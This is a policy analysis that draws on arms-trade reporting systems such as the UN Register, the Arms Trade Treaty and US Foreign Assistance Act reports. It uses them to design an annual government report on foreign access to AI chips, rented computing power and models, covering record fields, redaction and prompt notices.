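Arms sales raise many of the same worries about secrecy as AI, because they can involve company secrets, intelligence and private promises to allies. Governments have nevertheless reported on them for decades. Two of the main reporting systems are the UN Register of Conventional Arms and the annual reports that countries owe under the Arms Trade Treaty. Congress created two more in the Foreign Assistance Act, covering American arms exports (section 655) and the training of foreign soldiers (section 656).

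### What governments must report

| System | Deadline | Main contents | What governments may leave out | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | 31 May | Major weapons imported and exported, by country | Anything, because reporting is voluntary | Everyone |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 13 | 31 May | Number or value of weapons imported and exported, by country | Commercially sensitive and national security information | Other members, and the public if the reporting country agrees |
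| Section 655 | 1 February | Value and quantity of arms, services and training, by country | Certain intelligence activities | Congress, with the unclassified part online |
| Section 656 | 31 January | Purpose, place, cost and size of military training | Training for NATO members, Australia, Japan and New Zealand, unless a committee asks for it | Congress, with the unclassified part online |

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. It covers seven categories of major weapons, including battle tanks, combat aircraft and warships. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also asks for figures on small arms and light weapons, from pistols to portable missile launchers. Countries may also report what their armed forces already hold and what they bought from their own manufacturers.

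A country with no transfers to report should file a "nil" report, so that readers don't take a missing report to mean no transfers. UNODA also accepts a "rolling" nil report, which lasts three years if the country plans no transfers of major weapons in that time (UNODA, 2026). This saves a small foreign ministry some work, but a nil report filed in 2026 could be wrong by 2028.

The Arms Trade Treaty legally requires its members to report each year. They first reported in 2016, on their trade in 2015. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) explains that Article 13(3) lets each country report either the transfers it authorised or the ones that took place. The article doesn't list the facts a report must contain, but members have since agreed that each report should give at least the number of items or their value, and the final importing or exporting country. They can also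 add the model, the country of origin and the intended use. The secretariat must make the reports available to other members, but the treaty doesn't require it to publish them.

Section 655, the U.S. Code's *Annual military assistance report*, requires the president to report the arms the United States authorised or provided to each country. The report must distinguish arms the government gave or sold from those companies exported under licence. Section 656 requires much more detail about training. According to the U.S. Code (2021), the State and Defense Departments must give the purpose and location of each activity, the number of foreign personnel and their units. They may put sensitive parts in a classified annex.

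### How many countries report

UNODA received 75 national reports for the Register in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. That is 39 per cent of the UN's 193 members, although 175 countries have reported at least once. The low share is less of a problem because a few countries sell most of the world's weapons. UNODA says the largest exporters report fairly consistently, and therefore estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume.

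That estimate can quickly become wrong if a few of them stop reporting. Stohl and Bramlett list the 68 countries that had reported to the Register on their 2024 trade by 5 October 2025. The United States, Russia and France, three of the world's largest arms exporters, aren't on the list. They may have filed later, and some of their customers did report, but without reports from any of the three, the Register would lack the sellers' reports for a large part of the trade.

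The treaty's secretariat publishes more detailed figures on participation. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, shows that 70 of the 115 countries that owed a report on 2025 had submitted one by late August 2026:

| Year of trade | Reports due | Received by the next annual conference | Received by August 2026 | On time | Kept from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% | 49% | 8% |
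| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% | 44% | 35% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% | 44% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% | 41% | 30% |

(The last column is a share of the reports received, and the other percentages are shares of the reports due.)

Compared at the same stage, the reporting rate fell from 72 per cent for 2015 to 61 per cent for 2025, though the 2025 rate is higher than in most of the years between. The column for August 2026 shows a larger fall, from 87 per cent to 61, because countries have had ten years to send in their overdue reports for 2015 and only a few months for 2025.

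Countries that joined the treaty later also report less. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting (2026) calculated that 83 per cent of the 61 countries due to report in the first year did so for 2024, close to their original rate of 87 per cent. Overall, 68 per cent of the 113 countries due to report for 2024 had filed, so only about half of the 52 that became due later had done so.

Many of the missing countries are poor or small. Of the 41 that hadn't reported on 2024 by October 2025, 26 were among the UN's least developed countries, its small island developing states, or both. A ministry with two officials may have nobody free to fill in the form. But countries in these groups also sent nine of the 50 reports that arrived on time, and France was late, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain why reports are late or missing.

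#### Does a legal duty help?

In the first year of treaty reporting, 58 members supplied figures on small arms, while only 23 countries gave such figures to the voluntary Register. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026) also notes that nine African countries had reported small arms to the Register before 2015, and eight more have done so since the treaty took effect.

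The treaty's members chose to join it, so they were probably already more willing to report. Comparing the same countries' reporting under each system is fairer. For 2024, 72 treaty members had filed under the treaty by October 2025 and 62 had filed with the Register. A legal duty therefore now seems to increase reporting only a little.

One reason is that since 2022 a country has been able to tick a box on its treaty form that lets UNODA reuse the answers for the Register. Countries ticked it on 41 of the 70 reports for 2025. The change was easy to make and probably did more for participation in the Register than another appeal to governments would have.

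These figures measure whether governments filed a report, not whether they sold arms more responsibly. UNODA says that openness can encourage restraint and give early warning of a military build-up. Both effects are plausible, but a rise from 71 reports to 75 isn't evidence of either.

### What governments leave out

Only four countries kept their first treaty reports from the public, according to Costa and Holtom. Twenty-four withheld their reports for 2024. Based on the latest rates, if 70 countries filed and 70 per cent of them published, outsiders can read about 49 of the 115 reports due, or 43 per cent.

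The Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) argues that private reports make it harder for outsiders to spot problematic sales or dangerous accumulations of weapons. The best defence of private reports is that some governments would otherwise report nothing, and a private report at least reaches the other members. Stohl and Bramlett's count gives this defence some support, since ten of the 22 private reports for 2024 came from countries that had never filed any other kind. But eight came from countries that had switched from public to private reporting, so the option has also deprived the public of information it used to get.

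Some of these governments don't seem to need complete secrecy. Ten countries, including China and Brazil, kept their treaty reports for 2024 private but gave the Register public figures for the same year. China's public figures covered only exports of major weapons, so it may have wanted to protect its data on small arms. If so, it could have withheld those entries and published the rest. Stohl and Bramlett recommend that governments decide entry by entry what to withhold, rather than keep the whole report private.

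Public reports have gaps too. In 15 of the 50 public reports on 2024, governments indicated that they had withheld some information, in several cases because of the war in Ukraine. The Netherlands reported sending F-16 combat aircraft to Ukraine but didn't give the number. Poland left out its donations to Ukraine. Australia gave the value but not the quantity of the armed drones it sent.

The Dutch and Polish reports noted what was missing, so anyone adding up the figures knows that the total is too low. By contrast, the US law on export licence reports lets BIS remove entries about investigations without telling Congress how many it removed.

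Reports are harder to use when they combine figures. Norway described the destination of several exports as "multiple states", and Iceland gave the number of weapons without naming any country. Costa and Holtom found that seven of the countries with public reports always combine some of their small-arms figures, and another 17 have done so at least once. A reader of such a report can learn that a government exported 5,000 rifles, but not whether they went to Switzerland or to a country at war.

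In *Twelfth Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026), Control Arms, a coalition that campaigns for stricter rules on the arms trade, found that 68 per cent of the treaty's members had reported on 2024 by the time it began its analysis. Only 23 per cent had sent a report detailed enough to count as "meaningfully transparent". Where to draw that line is a matter of judgement, and Control Arms wants more openness, but the gap is wide enough to show clearly that the number of reports is a poor guide to how much the public can learn from them. Control Arms also found that more countries than the year before broke down their figures by type of weapon and separated authorised from actual transfers.

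### Checking the seller's report against the buyer's

Arms reports are easier to check than most disclosures because two governments can report the same sale. For a given seller, buyer, type of weapon and year, a researcher can compare the number the seller says it exported with the number the buyer says it imported. If the numbers differ, the researcher can ask both governments why.

The Small Arms Survey, a research group, ranked Britain as the world's tenth-largest importer of small arms and light weapons by value in an analysis published in 2020. Yet Britain's treaty reports for 2015 to 2021 listed no arms imports. Britain seems to have left imports out of these reports, since it began to include imports of major weapons in its report for 2022 and of small arms in its report for 2024. Someone with only the earlier reports could easily have concluded that Britain imported no arms in those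 seven years.

Some countries deliberately leave certain transfers out of their reports. The Czech Republic doesn't report imports from other EU countries, because those countries already report them as exports. If Germany reported sending 500 rifles to the Czech Republic, the Czech report would list none of them. This avoids counting the rifles twice, but it also leaves no second record that would reveal a mistake in Germany's report.

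Careful governments can report different figures for the same arms transfer because they count different things. Suppose a country licenses the export of 100 armoured vehicles in 2024 and ships 60 of them that year, but the last 20 shipped don't reach the buyer until January 2025. The total for 2024 is 100 if governments count licences, 60 if they count shipments and 40 if they count arrivals.

| What the report counts | Vehicles in 2024 |
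|---|---|
| Exports the seller authorised | 100 |
| Exports the seller shipped | 60 |
| Imports the buyer received | 40 |

All three figures are correct, but a researcher who didn't know the definitions might suspect that 60 vehicles had disappeared. Once both governments count deliveries and allow for ships still at sea, any remaining difference is much more worrying. If the seller shipped 60 and the buyer had received only 50 by March, someone should find out what happened to the other ten.

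In practice, countries often define exports differently. Of the 22 countries that publicly reported exports of major weapons in 2024, 12 gave actual exports, four gave authorised exports, three gave a mixture and three didn't specify. Britain said its figures included both types but didn't distinguish between them. Germany warned that its licences set a maximum quantity and can last for more than a year.

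The comparison also needs public reports from both countries. If each country has a 43 per cent chance of publishing, and the chances are independent, both will publish in only about 18 per cent of pairs (0.43 × 0.43). The share of trade covered by two reports is probably higher, because countries that trade more tend to report more often. Even so, moderate gaps in participation can make the figures much harder to check.

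A match between the buyer's and seller's reports doesn't prove they are accurate either, because the buyer's officials may have copied the seller's number, or both governments may have agreed to leave out the same sale.

### Published licence data in America, Britain and the Netherlands

The American government licenses most of the world's controlled AI chips, but its section 655 report on arms exports doesn't include them. The report covers weapons and military services, not the goods that BIS licenses, so a company could export a billion dollars' worth of H200s without changing the reported total.

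The reports also give totals by country. This is reasonable for fighter jets, since the buyer is nearly always the receiving country's government, but for chips, country totals would hide a buyer's foreign parent company.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2010 that reporting on American defence exports also had gaps and inconsistencies. The State Department licenses companies' exports while the Pentagon manages sales between governments, so no single office has all the data.

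Another weakness of the section 655 report is that one line depends on an expired law. The version of the statute in FindLaw's *Annual military assistance report* requires the report to give the value and quantity of exported "semiautomatic assault weapons" that are illegal under a particular section of US criminal law. The federal ban on such weapons expired in 2004, so it is unclear what this line should now contain. A reporting rule for AI could become unclear in the same way if it relied on a definition in another regulation, such as BIS's short-lived classification for model weights.

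Britain publishes more about its licensing decisions than the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does. Its annual report on strategic exports, which include weapons and civilian goods with military uses, gives how many licences officials issued, refused and withdrew. Costa and Holtom note that it also gives the reasons for refusing or revoking a licence. BIS's annual report has no such breakdown.

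The British totals are useful for judging whether officials have become stricter. Because they don't identify the companies involved, they wouldn't help anyone find a suspicious buyer or help BAE Systems work out a rival's prices.

The Netherlands goes further, with a report that covers licences for military goods, goods with both civilian and military uses, and instruments of torture. When the government refuses a military export, it publishes the destination, recipient, end user, items and reason. This matters for AI because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and the government decides which of the company's controlled machines can go to China. But the detailed list of refusals covers military goods, so it isn't evidence that the government would publish as much about a refused export of an ASML machine.

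Governments also have a practical reason to tell one another about refusals. A buyer the Netherlands has turned down may try Germany next, and German officials can make a better decision if they know about the refusal. EU members share refusals privately, as do countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international group that coordinates export controls. Costa and Holtom suggest that members of the Arms Trade Treaty could do the same through the treaty's information exchange. The public would still see only totals, but officials would learn of a refusal in time to stop a sale. The proposed 30-day notice to Congress before chip sales has a similar aim.

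### Which lessons apply to AI chips?

Chips can be counted in much the same way as weapons because they are physical objects with a maker, a model and a delivery address. Reports on chips should also be easier to collect, because a few companies make the best ones and the United States licenses most of their sensitive sales. The Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, depends on reports from 115 governments, many with very few staff. However, if the United States stopped publishing its figures on chips, there would be no substitute for them.

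Comparing exporters' and importers' reports could also work for AI chips. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports, which officials could compare with the shipments American suppliers report. Both sides would first need to agree on units. A server often contains eight chips, so 8,000 exported chips and 1,000 imported servers might be the same delivery.

The record should include the model of chip. In 2025 a group of government experts recommended that countries report the model or type of each weapon to the Register, because a broad category can hide large differences in capability. Likewise, a country gets far more computing power from 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips than from 10,000 H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China.

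The experience with licences and deliveries applies almost unchanged to chips. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had been delivered. Under the treaty's rules, a government could have correctly reported either figure, so a report on chips needs to include both.

However, location is a much weaker guide to who uses AI chips than to who uses weapons. If Poland imports a tank, the Polish army will probably drive it, but a Malaysian data centre may rent its chips to a Chinese company. The seller's and buyer's records could match without revealing the rental.

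### Why access to models is different

Arms reports count transfers, which doesn't work when the thing transferred can be copied. Suppose a developer sends one copy of a model's weights to a foreign cloud company, which makes 500 more to serve its customers. The developer would correctly report one copy and the cloud company 501, so the difference wouldn't be evidence of theft.

A government that imports 20 tanks one year and 30 the next has 50, apart from any it has lost or sold. Yearly counts of foreign AI users can't be added this way, because the 100 users of 2026 may be the same people as the 100 users of 2027. A provider can also end access without recovering anything. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's number of foreign users fell to zero within a day, then began to rise again less than three weeks later. A count on 31 December would miss the interruption.

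Resale is also hard to track. A customer can pass on access through its own app without shipping anything, so there are no customs papers to compare with the developer's records.

The Foreign Military Training Report is a better precedent for some kinds of model access because it counts people and activities instead of objects. If British scientists spent two weeks testing an unreleased American model, officials could record the purpose, place, dates and number of testers. They could do the same for a joint exercise in which allied officers use a restricted model. Section 656 requires the report to list military units instead of soldiers' names, which gives readers some idea of who gained a skill without exposing individuals.

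Readers still can't tell much from a count of trainees about what they learned or how they later used it. The report's exemptions would be an even bigger problem for AI. The law exempts NATO members, including Britain and Canada, as well as Australia and New Zealand, so the training report can leave out all four of America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence network unless a congressional committee asks for them. Congress presumably thought that training close allies needed less scrutiny, but those countries are also the most likely to get early or unusually deep access to American models. A report on AI access with the same exemptions could omit much of the foreign access that the US government has approved.

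## The case for a standard annual report, and what it would contain

An annual report on foreign access to AI could cover allies and rivals on the same form. Companies and the Commerce Department already hold much of the information, but they record it in different units and for different periods. Under a standard report, every supplier would answer the same questions about the same twelve months by the same date.

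### Why use one form?

Without common definitions, readers can't compare suppliers. Suppose two chipmakers each ship 10,000 chips to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups. The first sorts its sales by delivery address and reports no Chinese sales, while the second sorts by ultimate parent and reports 10,000. The first looks more cautious, although both made the same sales. Published figures also use different units. Business Today gives the US approvals for China in chips but Nvidia's later H200 sales there in dollars, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, so readers can't subtract the sales from the approvals.

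A fixed deadline makes a missing report easy to notice, provided readers know who owes one. The public still can't tell whether BIS submitted its first licence-by-licence report by August 2026. If Commerce had to publish a list of the companies that owe a report and mark each report as it arrived, a journalist could see which were missing the day after the deadline and ask about them. A deadline wouldn't guarantee that companies file on time, as late arms reports show.

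If the fields stay the same each year, the reports will also show trends over time. The 2021 release of Huawei and SMIC licences couldn't do this. According to Up News Info, BIS had approved more than nine in ten applications to supply SMIC, but readers had no matching figure for the six months before, so they couldn't tell whether that rate was normal.

If a report names the buyers, outsiders can find problems that they couldn't find from totals alone. The New York Times and Strider Technologies, a company that analyses public records, traced the owners of New Century Lettall Data Service, the Hong Kong company that Nvidia had sought to supply with 40,800 chips. According to RedState, they found that the company that owns the buyer's parent also owns 80 per cent of a Nanjing firm that makes parts for Chinese radar and missiles. RedState is a partisan outlet, and shared ownership doesn't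 show that the chips would have gone to the missile business. But a licensing officer should at least have asked about the connection, and nobody could have found it from an entry that gave only the destination and the number of chips.

### Who has proposed what

Several people have proposed parts of a report on chips, rented computing power and models, but it is unclear whether anyone has proposed a single one that covers all three.

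*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a register of frontier models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, the computing power used in training, its security and its test results, but not its foreign recipients. One of the paper's precedents, the US Federal Select Agent Program, comes closer to recording access. Laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must disclose who has access to them, and inspectors verify the disclosures.

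Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud providers would identify the largest customers for computing power but not people who only use a finished model. Wan and colleagues asked developers how many outsiders had special access to their models, but not which countries the outsiders came from. Public Law 119-34 has most of the fields needed for a licensed sale. Stohl and Bramlett advise deciding entry by entry what to withhold from arms reports, and this would work just as well for AI. The record below combines these ideas and adds fields for the route of access, the ultimate parent and the amount delivered.

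### The record, field by field

Each record would describe one supplier's dealings with one recipient, by one route, in one year. Most fields are simple, but some need a firm definition.

The *item* must be an exact chip model or model version, because a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The *route* should include company takeovers as well as shipments, rentals, online access, copies of weights and staff access. A takeover can give a foreign company control of a model without any shipment or login. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and how Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

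*List status* means the position of the recipient and its parent on the decision date, which is the date of the licence or, if the sale needs no licence, the date of the contract.

The *quantity* needs a unit that suits the route:

- for chips, the number of each model
- for rented computing power, chip-hours
- for online access to a model, the number of people with logins and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which most developers use for billing)
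- for weights, the number of organisations allowed to hold a copy, since the copies themselves cost nothing to make

The supplier gives the amount authorised separately from the amount delivered. The last field records what the government has withheld from the public and until when.

The companies in these three records are invented. Alder ships chips to a Malaysian data centre, Birch. Birch rents some of the chips to Cedar, a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent. Cedar also uses an American model made by Dogwood.

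| Field | Chips | Rented computing power | Model access | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Alder Chips, US | Birch Data, Malaysia | Dogwood AI, US | Company |
| Item or version | A200 chip | A200 chip | Dogwood 4.1 | Company |
| Route | Shipment | Rental over a network | Business account, API | Company |
| Recipient | Birch Data | Cedar Analytics | Cedar Analytics | Company |
| Country | Malaysia | Singapore | Singapore | Company |
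| Ultimate parent | Birch Holdings, Malaysia | Cedar Group, China | Cedar Group, China | Company, then BIS checks |
| List status on decision date | On no list, 4 January 2027 | Parent on Section 1260H list, 1 March 2027 | On no list, 10 February 2027 | Government |
| Purpose | Cloud services | Training a language model | Writing software | Company |
| Authorised | 10,000 chips | 4,320,000 chip-hours | 500 logins | Licence or contract |
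| Delivered or used | 6,000 chips | 3,000,000 chip-hours | 320 logins, 40 billion tokens | Company |
| Conditions | Screen all customers | No military clients | No training of rival models | Licence or contract |
| Checks | One visit, no problem found | Usage logs reviewed | None | Government |
| Withheld from the public | Recipient's name, until January 2029 | Purpose, until March 2029 | Nothing | Government |

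Cedar's rental licence covers 2,000 chips for 90 days, or 4,320,000 chip-hours (2,000 × 24 × 90). Cedar's parent company appears with two different statuses because the Pentagon listed it between the dates of the two records, and without those dates one of the records would look like a mistake.

#### Linking the records

Adding up the amounts delivered or used gives 6,000 + 3,000,000 + 320 = 3,006,320, but this total is meaningless because the amounts are in different units. Converting the units doesn't help much. Cedar's 3,000,000 chip-hours equal about 1,390 chips running continuously for 90 days, but adding those to Alder's 6,000 gives 7,390, which counts some chips twice because Cedar is renting some of the chips Alder delivered. Tokens can't be converted to chips at a fixed rate, because a large model needs far more computing power per token than a small one.

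Readers can directly add different suppliers' deliveries of the same chip. To add deliveries of different chips, they would first need to convert them to a common measure, such as BIS's total processing performance, and the result would still leave out differences in memory and networking.

Linking the records is more useful than adding them up. Cedar appears twice, once as a company training its own language model and once as a heavy user of an American one. Neither record is suspicious alone, but together they are a reason to ask whether Cedar is training its model on Dogwood's answers, which its contract forbids. The records can be linked only if both suppliers identify Cedar in the same way, so each organisation needs a permanent code. Banks already use one, the Legal Entity Identifier, to recognise a company under different spellings of its name.

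#### Dividing the work

Companies should report facts from their own contracts, invoices and logs. They should also be allowed to answer "unknown" if they explain how they tried to find out. Dogwood may not know who uses Cedar's products, and a company that had to answer anyway would probably guess.

The government should add the list status, licence decision, conditions and results of checks, because it has the original records and a supplier has an interest in making a sale look safe. It can also compare the ultimate parent that each supplier reports for the same buyer. If Alder reports a buyer as independent while Birch names a Chinese parent for it, BIS can ask both for their evidence.

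Commerce might struggle to enforce a general reporting duty against Birch, a Malaysian company, but could make annual reports a condition of the licence for Birch's chips. Dogwood needs no licence to serve Cedar, so Congress would probably have to create a reporting duty for Dogwood.

Congress would also need to make an exception to the confidentiality clause in export law, perhaps by listing the fields that Commerce must publish. Otherwise, the Secretary would have to decide each year that releasing them was in the national interest.

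### Publishing part of a record

BIS and the two congressional committees that oversee it could receive all the named records except any that could expose an intelligence source. The public would get a reduced version, and Commerce has several ways to reduce the report while keeping it useful.

Commerce could replace exact quantities with ranges, which protect prices and production plans fairly well but hide changes within a range. If a range runs from 1,000 to 10,000 chips, a buyer could go from 1,100 chips to 9,900 without changing the reported range. Ranges also hide repeated figures. In the November 2026 licence records, a range of 50,000 to 100,000 would have concealed that seven approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips.

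Delay is often better, because Congress and the public can still learn a great deal from old records, as the November release showed. Commerce might publish quantities after six months and buyers' names after a year. A company could ask for a longer delay if it showed that a particular entry would still help a competitor.

When Commerce removes information, it should publish the number of records affected and the reasons. A line might read, "312 records, of which 22 withheld: nine for investigations, eight for national security, five for trade secrets." Readers would then know that the totals were incomplete and roughly by how much. Commerce should give these counts worldwide, not by country, because a jump in records withheld for investigations in Malaysia could warn smugglers there.

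Each withheld field also needs an expiry date. On that date, Commerce publishes the field unless an official renews the secrecy in writing, with a reason. This puts the work on whoever wants to keep the field secret. Without a date, a field withheld for a six-month investigation could stay hidden for decades because nobody remembered to release it.

The public can't check the hidden entries, so an independent body should. The Government Accountability Office could take a random sample of records and compare them with invoices, usage logs and licence files. If it checked 100 records and found no errors, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all records were wrong. It would publish the error rate without the names.

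That audit wouldn't identify reports that a supplier had never filed. To do that, auditors would have to start with other records, such as customs papers or a data centre's list of installed chips, and check for matching reports.

### Recovering a hidden figure

Commerce could withhold a number correctly and still give it away. Suppose it publishes this table of chips delivered in a year, by the country of the buyer's ultimate parent, and agrees to withhold Alder's sales to Chinese-owned companies:

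| Supplier | China | Emirates | India | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | withheld | 9,000 | 6,000 | 19,000 |
| Elm | 2,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| Fir | 3,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 17,000 | 19,000 | 45,000 |

Anyone can subtract Alder's other sales from its total (19,000 − 9,000 − 6,000) and find that it sold 4,000 chips to Chinese-owned companies. Withholding Alder's figure for the Emirates as well doesn't help, because the China column gives the same answer (9,000 − 2,000 − 3,000). Commerce has to hide two figures in each row and each column that it changes:

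| Supplier | China | Emirates | India | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | withheld | withheld | 6,000 | 19,000 |
| Elm | withheld | withheld | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| Fir | 3,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 17,000 | 19,000 | 45,000 |

An ordinary reader now knows only that Alder and Elm together sold 6,000 chips to Chinese-owned companies, so Alder could have sold any number from zero to 6,000. But Elm knows that it sold 2,000 itself and can still work out that Alder sold 4,000. The repair therefore doesn't hide Alder's sales from Elm, the competitor that was probably the main reason for keeping them secret.

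A better fix is to withhold all nine figures in the middle of the table and publish only the totals. Elm would then learn that Alder and Fir together sold 7,000 chips to Chinese-owned companies, but not how many each sold. This works as long as at least three suppliers contribute to every total and the other two don't share their figures.

The real market often fails that test. Only Nvidia and AMD appear in the November records, so AMD could subtract its own 300,000 chips from the published total of 879,868 and get Nvidia's exact figure. If the committee had published only "800,000 to 900,000", AMD could still have worked out that Nvidia's figure was between 500,000 and 600,000. With only two suppliers, delaying publication protects them better than rounding the total.

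Names can leak in a similar way. In the three invented records, Commerce withholds Birch's name as the buyer of Alder's chips. But the rental record shows that Birch is a Malaysian data centre with A200 chips, so a reader could make a good guess at the buyer. Before publishing the report, officials would need to check it as a whole for such clues, not just record by record.

### Rivals, small firms and allies

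A hostile government could use the report to find gaps. If the report showed that BIS had made no checks in Indonesia, a smuggler would know to send shipments there. Commerce should therefore give the locations of checks only to Congress, and publish the worldwide number of checks and the share that found problems. The Chinese government can probably find out what its own companies received, so it would learn little from the figures for China. It would learn more from detailed figures for India or the Emirates, which is a reason to delay publishing them.

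The reporting threshold would also be public, and some customers would stay just below it. BIS already accepts this risk with its published licence threshold for rented computing power. It could reduce the risk by asking for records on a random sample of smaller customers each year.

Small companies could fairly object to filling in thirteen fields for every foreign customer. The European Union's chemicals law, which McKernon and colleagues describe, avoids a similar problem by requiring companies to register only the substances they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year. An AI report could likewise require named records only for large customers, with a single total for the rest. A cloud company with 3,000 foreign customers, two of them above the threshold, would file two records and one total.

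But the threshold should depend on the size of the customer's access, not the size of the supplier. A reseller with five staff could provide thousands of chips to a Chinese group, and if resellers that small were exempt, the group would know to approach one. McKernon and colleagues suggest other ways to limit the work, such as relying mainly on information that developers already have and grouping similar models into families. They would also set fines as a percentage of turnover, so the same offence would cost a small company less.

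Allies may dislike appearing beside China in a report about foreign access, especially if newspapers treat every entry as a security risk. Using the same form for all countries helps a little, because an entry then doesn't imply suspicion. The State Department could also show each government its own entries before publication and let it request a delay. A British test of an unreleased model could appear as "United Kingdom, government, safety testing, two weeks", without the testers' names or results.

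Exempting allies altogether would keep them happier, but it would recreate the gap in the military training report. It might also tempt the government to move a country into the exempt group just before a controversial sale.

### Will other countries do the same?

If the United States publishes an annual report on foreign access and other suppliers don't, some foreign customers may switch to those suppliers for more discretion. China is the most important of them because it makes both chips and leading models.

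In July 2026 China appeared to be moving towards tighter limits. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the authorities had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) about limiting exports of their most advanced models. The proposal the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October is narrower than that headline suggests. It would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI.

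For leading models, exporters would need a licence to send core technology abroad, including weights, source code and details of the design. ChinaTalk explains that a model is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

| Test | Chinese models that had met it by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None released, on Epoch AI's estimates |
| At least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) | Four |
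| In the global top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety | Depends on the ranking |

These tests would probably cover more models each year. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But developers could keep a model just under 2 trillion parameters, as ChinaTalk points out. A top-ten test is harder to avoid because its threshold rises as models improve, but rankings often differ, so two companies could interpret the same rule differently.

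Foreigners could still use China's best models online under the proposed export controls. The commerce ministry's explanation, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), puts apps, websites and API access outside the controls on large models. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company that used its own overseas servers could get automatic approval. The ministry also promised automatic approval for open-source releases and would exempt technology that is already public. The draft would therefore give Beijing a say over who may hold the weights of models that their developers keep private.

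The public comment period ended on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

#### China's register of exports

One part has been in force since 16 October. Chinese companies must now register before they export any of the 40 technologies. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the commerce ministry collects basic details of the exporter and recipient, the country or region, the technology and its use, and the expected value. ChinaTalk adds that companies must give a secrecy grade and describe any export made without a contract, which might include open releases.

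This is close to half of the model record. The main items don't include the recipient's ultimate parent or the amount eventually delivered, and an expected monetary value is only a forecast. Companies must also decide for themselves whether they need to register, and Akin says the scope of the duty is unsettled, so different companies may leave out different things.

The system can apparently work quickly. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster posted on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing deals, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in making the new duty look easy, and the post didn't specify how much detail the companies gave. If the claim is accurate, both companies took less than a week.

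China collects named records about transfers of model weights, while the United States no longer has a dedicated licence file for such transfers. But the records go to the ministry, which doesn't mention publishing them in its explanation. Sceptics are probably right that China won't match a public American report.

That objection is weaker than it seems, because the main readers of an American report would be Congress and the American public, who could use it to judge their own government's decisions whatever China published. Without a Chinese report, they would lose a chance to compare an American supplier's figures with a foreign government's, but countries such as Malaysia and the Netherlands are better partners for that than China.

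The loss of customers is a more serious drawback. A company that wants no public record of its AI use can already download a Chinese open model instead. Delaying the release of customer names would reduce the incentive to switch but not remove it.

China and the United States may find it easier to exchange warnings than annual figures. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported in October that the two governments had made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. That system might cover the theft of a dangerous model, but it wouldn't cover ordinary sales.

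### Annual reports and prompt notices

Even a complete annual report would often arrive too late to act on. If companies had to report by 31 March each year, Congress would have read about the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 nine months after it ended. McKernon and colleagues' twice-yearly updates would shorten the wait, but leading models can change several times in six months.

Suppliers could instead send BIS a short notice within 15 days of a large change, the same deadline that Commerce proposed in 2024 for reports of foreign training runs. A notice might be due when:

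- a new customer passes the reporting threshold
- a customer's access doubles compared with the last annual report
- a customer gets a new ultimate parent
- a foreign government or military gains access to a restricted model
- a supplier learns that someone has stolen weights or diverted chips

Each notice would need only a few fields, and the supplier could complete the record later. BIS would pass the notices to the congressional committees. The public would see the number of notices, and the details whose release had been delayed, in the annual report.

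Suppose Cedar's rental grows from 500 chips to 5,000 on 1 February 2027. Another customer's access grows by 8 per cent every month. Each increase looks small, but after a year the customer has about two and a half times as much access (1.08¹² ≈ 2.5).

| What BIS needs to know | Annual report only | Prompt notices only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's sudden increase | By 31 March 2028 | By 16 February 2027 | By 16 February 2027 |
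| The other customer's steady growth | In the next report | Never, if only sudden jumps count | In the tenth month |
| All foreign access at the end of the year | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrections to earlier notices | There are none to correct | Only if someone remembers | In the annual report |

With both annual reports and notices, BIS catches steady growth of 8% a month in the tenth month, because the supplier compares each month with the last annual report and access has by then more than doubled (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16). With notices alone, nobody has a fixed starting figure. Nobody can add up the notices to find the total either, because they describe only changes and leave out customers whose access stayed the same.

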